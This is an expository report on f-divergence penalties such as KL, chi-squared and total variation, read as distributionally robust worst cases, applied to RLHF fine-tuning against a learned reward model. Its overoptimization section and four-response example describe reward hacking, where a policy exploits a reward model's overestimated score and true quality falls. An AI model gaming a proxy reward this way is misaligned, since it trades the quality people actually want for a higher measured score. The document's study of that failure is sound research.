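# f-divergence penalties as protection against a worst case: KL, chi-squared and reward-model error

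## What f-divergences, reward models and worst cases are

An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best-known f-divergences are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence. Statisticians and operations researchers use them to ask how badly a decision could turn out if their probability model is somewhat wrong. When developers of large language models train a model to score highly on some measure of quality, they subtract a penalty, usually a KL divergence, that grows as the model drifts from the version they started with.

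Convex duality, a tool from optimization theory, links the two uses. It turns a divergence penalty into a worst case, meaning the worst result an imagined opponent could cause within certain limits. The measure of quality is often a learned model, which can be wrong. The limits depend on the divergence, so a developer who picks KL over chi-squared is also picking which of the model's errors to protect against.

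### Density ratios and divergences

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the density ratio of an outcome is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. An outcome with probability 0.01 under P and 0.10 under Q has a density ratio of 10. The average of this ratio under P is always 1, because the probabilities in Q sum to 1.

To build an f-divergence, choose a convex function f (one whose graph curves upward) with f(1) = 0, apply it to every density ratio, and average under P:

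D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(Q/P) ]

Here E_P means the average under P. The divergence is 0 if Q equals P. It cannot be negative, because f is convex, so the average of f is at least f of the average, which here is f(1) = 0. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the family to work by Imre Csiszár and by Ali and Silvey in the 1960s.

The KL divergence, KL(Q‖P), comes from f(t) = t log t, with natural logarithms throughout. It equals the average log density ratio under Q. The chi-squared divergence, χ², comes from f(t) = (t − 1)². It equals the variance of the density ratio under P, since the ratio averages 1 under P. Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² is the average density ratio under Q. Reinforcement learning theorists call this average a coverage coefficient, because it is large when Q often produces outcomes that P rarely does.

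For small shifts, KL ≈ ½χ², because t log t is approximately (t − 1) + ½(t − 1)² near t = 1, and the first term averages to zero. A chi-squared penalty of (λ/2)χ² therefore matches a KL penalty of λKL when Q stays close to P, and this report uses that scaling from here on. The two penalties differ for large shifts. At a density ratio of 100, t log t is about 461 and ½(t − 1)² is about 4,900.

Papers differ on whether the definition of the chi-squared divergence includes a factor of ½. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) include it. Kuhn and his co-authors leave it out, as does *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Just after defining the divergence with the ½, Huang and colleagues write the penalty as the coverage coefficient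 itself, which doubles its weight. The difference rarely matters for a theorem, but anyone copying a value of λ from one paper into another should check the factor each time.

The names for the direction of KL are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues call KL(Q‖P) the "reverse" KL when Q is the trained model and P the starting one. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity the "forward" KL, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide than the name.

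### Worst cases over distributions

Suppose a decision earns a reward r that depends on a random outcome, and P is the decision-maker's best guess at the distribution of outcomes. Decision-makers ordinarily consider the average reward under P. A cautious one instead chooses a set of distributions that might be the true one, called the ambiguity set, and considers the worst-case expectation, which is the lowest average reward under any distribution in the set. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

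It helps to imagine an opponent who picks the distribution, here the distribution adversary. An f-divergence can restrain this opponent in two ways, and Levy and colleagues set them side by side for chi-squared. (They write about losses, which an adversary wants to raise, so the signs flip for rewards.) In the ball form, the adversary may choose any Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius ρ:

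minimize E_Q[r] subject to D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

In the penalty form there is no boundary, but the adversary pays a price λ for each unit of divergence:

minimize E_Q[r] + λD_f(Q‖P)

A small ρ or a large λ means a weak adversary. In well-behaved cases, solving the ball problem amounts to finding the λ at which the penalized adversary would stop at the ball's boundary. That λ depends on the rewards, so fixing λ is not equivalent to fixing ρ when the rewards change. Levy and colleagues handle the ball form this way, searching over λ together with the other variables.

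### Fine-tuning on a learned reward

Here, a policy is a distribution over responses to a prompt, which a language model provides. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before the training in question, typically after it has learned to imitate good answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response a beats response b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward. A response whose reward is 2 higher than another's is therefore preferred about 88% of the time. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

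The fitted score is the proxy reward. What the annotators, or the designers, care about is the true reward, and the reward error Δ is the proxy reward minus the true one. In the second stage the developers train a policy π to maximize

E_π[proxy reward] − λKL(π‖π_ref)

with the KL term averaged over prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the general formulation and notes that many other regularizers have appeared in one generation of models and vanished in the next, while the KL distance has remained. The letters vary here too: Huang and colleagues multiply the divergence by β, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues multiply it by 1/β, so a large β means a strong penalty in one paper and a weak one in the other.

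Some developers limit KL instead of penalizing it. This is the ball form again, except that the limit applies to the policy instead of the adversary. Reward error is only one reason to keep the penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, compares runs with and without a KL penalty. Training stayed stable with the penalty, but without it the model's outputs lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. The comparison is evidence about training stability, but it does little to show whether KL is the right protection against a faulty reward model.

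### Overoptimization

Optimizing a policy hard enough against the proxy reward can make the true reward stop rising and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. In mild cases the policy gains less than the proxy indicates, while in bad cases it ends up worse than the reference policy and sometimes produces nonsense.

The effect is hard to measure with people, because reliable estimates need a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score along the way. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the gold score under best-of-n sampling (draw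 n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward) followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at its starting level by d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning the fit was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more comparisons pushed the decline back.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings. They also point out that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect, and a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a lot with little increase in KL.

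In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the useful amount of KL divergence to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the best achievable gain grows like the square root of min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K beyond roughly log M therefore brings no further gain. They tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score closely tracked the square root of log M. Because the useful amount of KL grows logarithmically with M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 6 units.

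Huang and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage. The reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy, so it has little data on the kinds of responses an optimized policy moves toward, and optimization favors those whose reward is overestimated. The location of the errors matters as much as their number. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of only the best responses with proxies that are inaccurate on the rest. Errors among the best responses appeared harmless at small KL but severely reduced the win rate as KL grew, while a proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the ideal curve.

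### An example with four responses

A single prompt with four possible responses is enough to show most of this.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Reward error Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy reward has mean 0.78 and variance 1.4516, and the true reward has mean 0.68. The reward model is exactly right on 99% of the reference policy's outputs, so a tester sampling from that policy would see the error about once in a hundred draws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar example with three responses, where the rarest has a 2% probability, the lowest true quality and the highest proxy reward.

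Now move the policy in three ways and compare the costs.

| Policy | KL | ½χ² | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 0.01 from response 1 to response 3 | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Raise response 4 to 0.10, shrink the others in proportion | 0.144 | 0.409 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| Always give response 4 | 4.61 | 49.5 | 10 | 0 |

Both divergences penalize the small, real improvement equally. Raising the probability of response 4 to 0.10 is a small example of overoptimization, because it doubles the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. With λ = 3, this policy scores higher than the reference policy under the KL penalty (1.62 − 0.43 = 1.19, against 0.78) but lower under the chi-squared penalty (1.62 − 1.23 = 0.39). A larger λ could make the KL penalty strict enough too, but it would also discourage real improvements.

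### Two adversaries

Divergence penalties answer two different questions, and people often run them together because the formulas look so alike.

One question concerns the distribution adversary. The rewards are fixed and correct, the probabilities are in doubt, and the adversary pays the divergence for moving them:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + λD_f(Q‖P)

In the example, with the reference policy as P and the proxy reward as r, an adversary could shift 0.10 of probability from response 3 to response 1. This lowers the average reward by 0.20 and makes ½χ² about 0.036, so under the chi-squared penalty the shift benefits the adversary at any λ below about 5.5. The dual formula replaces this search over distributions with a much smaller calculation. But this kind of adversary changes only the probabilities of responses and accepts the reward model's scores, including the 10 assigned to response 4.

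The other question is the one that fine-tuning raises. Here the policy pays the divergence, and it is trying to raise the reward:

max over π of E_π[r] − λD_f(π‖π_ref)

Brekelmans and colleagues show that the penalty in this formula contains an implicit reward adversary, an "imagined adversary" who changes the reward function and leaves the probabilities alone. A policy's penalized score equals what it would earn under the worst reward function in a set determined by the divergence. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) had already linked regularized objectives to adversarial rewards in this way. Cutting the reward of response 4 from 10 to 0 lowers the average reward of the reference policy by 0.10, and that of the policy that gives response 4 a tenth of the time by 1.00. Whether a given penalty protects against a cut of that size depends on f, on λ and on how far the policy has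 moved from the reference policy.

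## How a divergence penalty becomes a worst-case expectation

The distribution adversary picks a distribution Q to make E_Q[r] + λD_f(Q‖P) as small as possible. For a language model, Q has one entry for every possible response, so nobody can search over it directly. Convex duality replaces that search with a search over a single number, η:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + λD_f(Q‖P) = max over η of η − λE_P[f*((η − r)/λ)]

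Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, so f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The right-hand side needs only an average under P, the distribution one can sample from. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (Tang, Liu and Xu, 2024) applies the formula to a decision-maker who is unsure how the environment will respond to an action. In that setting, r is the value of the next state, and the adversary changes the probabilities of reaching it.

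### The derivation

Write L for the density ratio, so that Q is L times P. Averages under Q then become averages under P, since E_Q[r] = E_P[Lr], and the adversary's objective is

E_P[ Lr + λf(L) ]

For Q to be a probability distribution, L must be nonnegative and average 1 under P. The second condition makes the problem hard because raising the ratio of one outcome means lowering the ratio of another.

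Duality turns the condition into a charge. Add η(1 − E_P[L]) to the objective. For any genuine distribution this term is zero, so it changes nothing, and the objective becomes

η + E_P[ L(r − η) + λf(L) ]

If we drop the condition, the adversary can use any nonnegative ratios. This extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so the result is at or below the true worst case. The problem also splits into separate problems, one per outcome. For an outcome with reward r, the adversary picks the t ≥ 0 that minimizes t(r − η) + λf(t). This minimum is −λ times the largest value of t(η − r)/λ − f(t), which is −λf*((η − r)/λ) by the definition of f*. Averaging over outcomes gives the right-hand side of the formula.

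The calculation also gives the worst-case distribution. Where f is smooth and the best ratio is positive, that ratio satisfies f′(L) = (η − r)/λ. Because f′ rises with L, outcomes with lower rewards get higher ratios. λ controls how strongly the ratio responds to the reward.

Kuhn and colleagues give η an economic meaning, which they trace to Ben-Tal and Teboulle. In terms of rewards, the decision-maker takes a sure amount η now and accepts a charge that depends on how far the eventual reward falls short of η. The best η balances the sure amount against the charge.

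### When the two sides are equal

So far the right-hand side is only a lower bound. If some η makes the separately chosen ratios average exactly 1 under P, those ratios define a distribution whose penalized reward equals the bound. No distribution can get below the bound, so this one is the worst case and the two sides are equal. Maximizing the right-hand side over η already finds this η, because the slope in η is 1 minus the average ratio, and the slope is zero at the maximum.

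A poorly chosen η gives a number below the true worst case, so the error is on the side of caution.

The simple argument can fail in two cases. If f is linear on some interval, the best ratio can jump as η rises, and the average can skip over 1. At the jump, several ratios are equally good for the adversary, who can mix them to bring the average to 1. If f(t)/t stays bounded as t grows, η has an upper limit, and some probability can be left unassigned. The last part of this section explains where that probability goes.

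For the ball form, Kuhn and colleagues prove equality when the average reward under P is not plus infinity, f is continuous at 1, and the radius ρ is positive. They treat the worst-case value as a function of the radius and the total probability mass, and let the mass vary around 1. This function is convex, and taking the conjugate of a convex function twice returns the same function in the interior of the region where it is finite. The conditions on f and ρ guarantee that the original problem, where the mass is 1, lies in that interior, because scaling P up or down slightly then keeps the divergence below ρ. For the penalty form, they cite a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle that covers functions that are smooth and curved near 1 and grow faster than linearly, including those for KL and chi-squared.

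### From a price to a limit

The same trick works for the ball form: charge λ for each unit of divergence above ρ and refund λ for each unit below it. At a fixed λ this is the penalty problem with a constant λρ subtracted. Optimizing λ as well gives

min of E_Q[r] subject to D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ = max over λ ≥ 0 and η of η − λρ − λE_P[f*((η − r)/λ)]

When η is optimized for each λ, the slope of the right-hand side in λ is D_f(Q‖P) − ρ, where Q is the distribution the penalized adversary chooses at that λ. A positive slope means Q lies outside the ball, so λ has to rise. At the maximum, Q normally lies on the boundary of the ball. The exception is when the ball is so large that the adversary can put all the probability on the outcome with the lowest reward. Then λ is 0 and the worst case is that reward.

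Away from the best η, a small λ can produce enormous ratios and therefore enormous slopes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (2023), which uses this ball formula for sequential decisions, mentions unbounded gradients as the reason some researchers switch to the penalty. The penalty also needs less computation. For chi-squared, the number of gradient evaluations Levy and colleagues need to reach accuracy ε grows like 1/ε² with a penalty and like 1/ε³ with a ball. Tang and colleagues compared the two forms in simulations, including one about when to exercise a stock option, and found that the penalty with a suitable λ led to the same robust policies as the ball and took less computation.

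The value of λ also limits how far the adversary moves from P. Staying at P incurs no penalty, so the adversary moves only if doing so lowers the expected reward by at least the penalty. Its divergence from P therefore cannot exceed (E_P[r] − r_min)/λ, where r_min is the lowest reward. In the example with four responses, the mean proxy reward is 0.78 and the lowest is 0, so at λ = 3 the divergence is at most 0.26. Tang and colleagues use a looser bound of this kind to work out which environments their data must cover.

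### Total variation, worked in full

Total variation is the f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and also the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. Moving 0.01 of probability from one response to another changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so the penalty is 0.01λ whichever responses are involved.

This flat price makes the problem solvable by hand. Whatever probability the adversary moves should go to the outcome with the lowest reward. Moving a unit there from an outcome with reward r lowers the average by r − r_min and costs λ. The adversary therefore empties every outcome whose reward is above r_min + λ and leaves the others alone. A unit of emptied probability now contributes r_min in reward plus λ in penalty, and an untouched unit still contributes r, so the worst case is

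E_P[min(r, r_min + λ)]

The dual gives the same answer. For total variation, f*(s) is the larger of s and −½ when s ≤ ½, and infinite when s > ½. Keeping f* finite requires (η − r)/λ to be at most ½ for every outcome, so η can be at most r_min + λ/2. For η up to this ceiling, the right-hand side of the dual simplifies to E_P[min(r, η + λ/2)]. This expectation never falls as η rises, so the ceiling is the best choice of η, and substituting it gives the formula above.

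In the example, the proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 10, with reference probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. At λ = 3, the formula clips the reward of 10 to 3 and gives 0.30 + 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.71. The adversary has moved the 0.01 probability on response 4 to response 1, which removes 0.10 of expected reward and adds a penalty of 0.03. With η = 1 instead of the ceiling of 1.5, the bound would be 0.705.

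If total variation is limited to ρ = 0.10 instead, the adversary takes probability from the highest-reward responses first, all 0.01 from response 4 and then 0.09 from response 3, and the average falls from 0.78 to 0.50. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general rule. In terms of rewards, the worst-case average is ρ times the lowest reward plus (1 − ρ) times the average over the worst 1 − ρ share of outcomes. The dual gives the same value, since E_P[min(r, λ)] − 0.10λ is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

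This case also shows a limit of replacing a divergence ball with a penalty. The penalized adversary moves 0.01 of probability when λ is slightly above 2 and 0.20 when λ is slightly below 2. At exactly 2, every amount in that range is equally good for it. No choice of λ therefore forces it to move exactly 0.10, even though the constrained and penalized worst-case values match once λρ is subtracted.

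The practical advantage of the penalty form is that it leaves nothing to optimize. The algorithms that Tang and colleagues compare against use a total variation ball, and must search separately over the dual variable for each feature of the environment at each time step. Tang and colleagues' closed form removes these searches.

### Divergences as a supremum over test functions

The derivation held the rewards fixed and looked for the worst Q. One can also hold Q fixed and use the same inequality to measure its divergence from P. By the definition of f*, f(t) ≥ st − f*(s) for every s and t. Put the density ratio in place of t and any function g of the outcome in place of s, then average under P:

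D_f(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[g] − E_P[f*(g)]

g is called a test function. If we set g = (η − r)/λ and rearrange, we get back the lower bound on the adversary's objective, so the two results are the same inequality.

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, prove that the divergence equals the supremum of the right-hand side over all g. The best g is f′(Q/P) at each outcome, or any slope between the left and right ones where f has a corner. They wanted the result for estimation, because a statistician with samples from two unknown distributions can't compute density ratios but can average a function over each sample and search for the function that maximizes the right-hand side. With f(t) = −log t, the maximizing function also gives the density ratio. If the family of functions being searched doesn't contain the best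 g, the bound stays below the true divergence however much data there is.

Adding a constant to g can tighten the bound considerably, partly because more than one f gives the same divergence. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because the density ratio averages 1, but it does change the conjugate f*. For KL, f(t) = t log t has the conjugate e^(s−1). Kuhn and colleagues instead use f(t) = t log t − t + 1, whose conjugate is e^s − 1.

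Raising the probability of response 4 from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a policy Q whose KL divergence from the reference policy P is 0.144. With a quarter of the proxy reward as the test function g, the first conjugate gives a lower bound of −0.081 on this divergence, which is useless because divergences are never negative. The second gives 0.084. Adding the best constant to g raises both bounds to 0.127. The two versions of f differ only in how they center g, and optimizing the constant corrects for this. For KL, the best constant has a formula, and substituting it gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound, E_Q[g] − log E_P[e^g]. In the adversary's problem, η serves as this constant.

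For chi-squared, Kuhn and colleagues optimize the scale of g as well as the constant, which leads to

χ²(Q‖P) = sup over g of (E_Q[g] − E_P[g])² / Var_P(g)

where Var_P is the variance under P. With the proxy reward as g, the ratio is 0.484, against a true χ² of 0.818 for the same policy. A function that is 1 on response 4 and 0 elsewhere gives 0.818 exactly, because the policy changes the odds of response 4 and nothing else. Rearranged, the formula limits what a policy can do to any average: moving from P to Q cannot change the mean of g by more than the square root of χ² times the variance of g under P.

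### Five penalties compared

Each row below follows from the recipe above. "Reverse KL" here means KL(P‖Q), with the reference first.

| Penalty | f(t) | f*(s) | Worst-case density ratio | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | e^(s−1) | proportional to e^(−r/λ) | only outcomes P can produce |
| ½χ² | ½(t − 1)² | ½max(s + 1, 0)² − ½ | max(1 + (η − r)/λ, 0) | only outcomes P can produce |
| Total variation | ½ × the distance from t to 1 | max(s, −½) for s ≤ ½, otherwise infinite | 0 above r_min + λ, 1 below it, with the removed mass added at r_min | any outcome |
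| Reverse KL | −log t | −1 − log(−s) for s < 0, otherwise infinite | λ/(r − η), plus any leftover mass at r_min | any outcome |
| Density ratio capped at c | 0 up to c, infinite beyond | c × max(s, 0) | c for r below η, 0 for r above η | only outcomes P can produce, at most c times as often |

The shapes differ most at high rewards. KL lowers the probability of a high-reward outcome but never to zero, while chi-squared sets it to zero once the reward exceeds η + λ. Reverse KL can't give zero probability to any outcome that has positive probability under P, because −log t is infinite at 0. Its ratio also falls only slowly as the reward grows.

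The cap is a limit written as a penalty, which is 0 within the limit and infinite beyond it. Multiplying 0 or infinity by λ changes nothing, so λ drops out and the dual becomes the maximum over η of η − cE_P[max(η − r, 0)]. Its value is the average reward over the worst 1/c share of outcomes, known in finance as conditional value at risk. In the example, a cap of 1.25 gives the worst 80% of outcomes, which are responses 1 and 2, and their average reward is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Levy and colleagues also add a small KL term to the cap, which makes the weight on outcomes fall gradually from c to 0 instead of suddenly and makes the objective easier to optimize.

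### Probability where the reference has none

The density ratio of Q to P is undefined when P gives an outcome probability 0 and Q doesn't. To find how much such an outcome adds to the divergence, let its probability be p under P and q under Q, and let p shrink toward 0 while q stays fixed. The outcome contributes p·f(q/p), which equals q·f(t)/t at t = q/p. As p shrinks, t grows without limit, so the contribution approaches q times the limit of f(t)/t for large t.

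For KL, f(t)/t is log t, and for ½χ² it is roughly t/2. Both grow without bound as t increases, so putting any probability on an outcome that P never produces incurs an infinite penalty. Neither an adversary nor a policy subject to the penalty can do so. For total variation, f(t)/t approaches ½, and taking the probability away from other outcomes adds another ½, for a total penalty of 1 per unit of probability moved. For reverse KL, f(t)/t approaches 0, so the only penalty comes from reducing the probability of outcomes that P does produce.

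Suppose there is a fifth response with reward −5 that the reference policy never produces. At λ = 3, the worst cases under KL and chi-squared do not change. Under total variation, the worst case drops from 0.71 to −2, because every other reward is more than 3 above −5 and the adversary therefore moves all the probability to the new response. Under reverse KL, the worst case drops from 0.64 to −0.08, and the adversary puts about 47% of the probability on the new response. If rewards outside P's support have no lower limit, the worst cases under total variation and reverse KL have none either, however large λ is.

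When P is a list of past observations, a KL or chi-squared adversary can reweight those observations but cannot add an event missing from the list. Whether that is a strength depends on what the decision-maker fears. Total variation allows for such events, but the worst-case expectation then depends on the lowest possible reward. Many papers avoid this by requiring Q to stay within P's support for every divergence, a restriction that Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Ben-Tal and others in 2013. r_min is then the lowest reward that P can produce. Other papers omit this restriction, but their formulas look almost identical.

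The distinction is less sharp for language models, because the final softmax gives every possible next token a positive probability. Every response of allowed length can therefore occur, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. The important factor is then how quickly the penalty rises as the reference probability falls. The table shows the penalty for moving 1% of the probability onto a single rare response, with that 1% taken proportionally from all the others.

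| Reference probability of the response | KL | ½χ² | Total variation | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.082 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One in a trillion | 0.220 | 50 million | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The KL penalty grows to infinity as the response's probability approaches zero, but very slowly. Making the response a million times rarer less than triples its KL penalty, while its chi-squared penalty grows a millionfold.

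## The KL penalty: exponential reweighting and the Donsker–Varadhan formula

With a KL penalty, the best η has a formula, so the worst case needs no search:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + λKL(Q‖P) = −λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)]

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The bound of the same name in the previous section becomes this one when −r/λ replaces the test function g. Only one distribution reaches the minimum. Call it Q*. Its density ratio to P is

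Q*/P = exp(−r/λ) / E_P[exp(−r/λ)]

The numerator is largest for the worst outcomes, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### The proof

The conjugate recipe gives the formula by substituting the best η, which is λ − λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)], into the dual. A more direct proof compares an arbitrary Q with Q*. Hashidate (2026) gives it in a few lines in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*.

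Write Z for E_P[exp(−r/λ)]. Taking logs of the density ratio gives log(Q*/P) = −r/λ − log Z. Now split log(Q/P) into log(Q/Q*) plus log(Q*/P) and average under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − E_Q[r]/λ − log Z

Multiply by λ and rearrange:

E_Q[r] + λKL(Q‖P) = −λ log Z + λKL(Q‖Q*)

Only the last term depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q*. So Q* is the worst case and −λ log Z is its value. An adversary who chooses some other Q loses λKL(Q‖Q*).

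### What the adversary does

In the four-response example, with λ = 10, the adversary chooses these probabilities:

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference probability | Density ratio | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

The adversary lowers the average proxy reward from 0.78 to 0.665. Adding the penalty of 0.053 gives a worst case of 0.718. More than half of the fall comes from making response 4 rarer, although its true reward is 0 and losing it would do no harm. The adversary cannot change the scores or add responses that P never produces, so a policy that always gives response 4 has a worst case of 10.

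For any two outcomes, the adversary multiplies the odds of the worse one against the better one by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. A gap equal to λ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of 10λ multiplies them by about 22,000. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, compares this reweighting to a statistical version of Murphy's law.

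Exponential reweighting can raise the probability of a rare disaster abruptly. Suppose λ is still 10 and a decision earns 0, except for a disaster with probability 1 in 1,000. If the disaster loses 50, the adversary raises its probability to about 13%, and the worst case is −1.4. If it loses 100, the probability rises to 96% and the worst case is −31.4, while the ordinary average is only −0.1. The probability reaches 50% at a loss of about 69. For a disaster ten times rarer, that loss is only 23 higher, because the KL penalty for making a rare outcome likely grows with the logarithm of its rarity.

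### Mean, variance and the third-order term

When λ is large compared with the spread of rewards, one can expand the formula in powers of 1/λ:

−λ log E_P[exp(−r/λ)] = E_P[r] − Var_P(r)/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the reward from its mean, which is positive when the extreme rewards lie mostly above the mean. As QuantEcon points out, all terms after the variance vanish if rewards follow a normal distribution, so mean minus variance/(2λ) is exact. In that case, the adversary lowers the mean by variance/λ and doesn't change the variance. The penalty adds back half of that reduction, which explains the 2 in the formula.

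Variance penalizes a reward far above the mean as much as one equally far below it, and the third-order term starts to correct this. In the example at λ = 10, the mean minus variance/(2λ) is 0.707. The third-order term adds 0.013, which gives 0.721, and the exact value is 0.718. Response 4 accounts for nearly all of κ₃ (7.84 out of 7.95). It inflates the variance, but an adversary who removes it can take away at most the 0.10 it contributes to the mean.

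If response 4 had a reward of −10 instead, the second-order formula, mean minus variance/(2λ), would give 0.494. The third-order term would lower that estimate by 0.019, and the exact worst case would be 0.469. So the second-order formula gives values that are too low for rare windfalls and too high for rare disasters. For the disaster with a loss of 50, it gives −0.17 instead of −1.4.

The expansion deteriorates quickly as λ falls. With the original rewards:

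| λ | Exact worst case | Mean − variance/(2λ) | With the third-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.622 | 0.538 | 0.685 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.054 | 1.379 |

At λ = 1, the third-order version is greater than the mean of 0.78, but a worst-case value cannot exceed the mean. When λ is below about 0.93, mean minus variance/(2λ) is less than the lowest reward. Monotone mean-variance preferences fix this second problem.

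### When the worst case is minus infinity

The formula requires E_P[exp(−r/λ)] to be finite. Bounded rewards, which Hashidate assumes, guarantee this, but with unbounded losses the expectation may be infinite. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean s, the expectation is finite only for λ above s, so a cautious decision-maker cannot choose λ freely. If the tail of the losses falls more slowly than any exponential, the expectation is infinite for every λ, and the worst case is minus infinity even when the average loss under P is modest.

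For example, suppose that under P the loss exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x ≥ 1, so the mean loss is 2. The adversary samples from P with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 from P conditioned on the loss exceeding x. The mean loss under that conditional distribution is 2x, so the overall mean rises by 0.01 × (2x − 2). The KL divergence from P is at most 0.01 × log(x²), because conditioning P on an event of probability 1/x² gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is log(x²).

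At x = 1,000, the average loss rises by about 20, while the penalty with λ = 10 is at most 1.4. As x increases further, the rise in loss grows in proportion to x, but the penalty grows only in proportion to log x. A larger λ increases the x needed for the rise in loss to exceed the penalty, but such an x exists for any λ.

This is easy to miss in data. An average over a finite sample is always finite, so the estimated worst case is finite too, but it keeps falling without limit as more losses are added. Capping the losses makes the true worst case finite, but if the cap is high, the result depends mostly on the cap.

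High rewards don't cause this problem here, because exp(−r/λ) shrinks toward zero as r grows. When the KL penalty applies to the policy instead, the sign in the exponent flips, and high rewards do cause the problem if the reward error has a heavy upper tail.

### Multiplier and variational preferences

Control engineers used the formula before economists did. David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981 studied controllers that minimize an exponential average of costs, and *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) traces the economic work back to Jacobson. In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed the penalty form to describe someone who has a best guess P but doesn't fully trust it. Economists call the penalty form multiplier preferences and the ball form constraint preferences.

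The KL ball and the KL penalty treat small stakes differently. If every reward is halved, the adversary restricted to the ball still picks the same distribution, so the deduction from the mean halves. The penalty's deduction is roughly variance/(2λ), so it falls to about a quarter of its original size. Someone with multiplier preferences (the penalty) is therefore nearly indifferent to doubt about small bets, while someone with constraint preferences (the ball) is not. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the two kinds of preferences can be observationally equivalent and still rank streams of consumption differently.

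Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, put both into one family. Their decision-maker ranks options by

min over Q of E_Q[u] + c(Q)

where u is the utility of an outcome, which captures attitudes to risk, and c is a cost for each distribution, which captures attitudes to not knowing the probabilities. Setting c = λKL gives multiplier preferences. If c is zero inside a set of distributions and infinite outside it, the result is the older rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, who in 1989 proposed taking the worst case over a set.

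The family is too broad to single out KL. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that one extra condition on a person's observable choices, the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, is enough to identify their cost as KL. Under this principle, if two options give the same result whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is.

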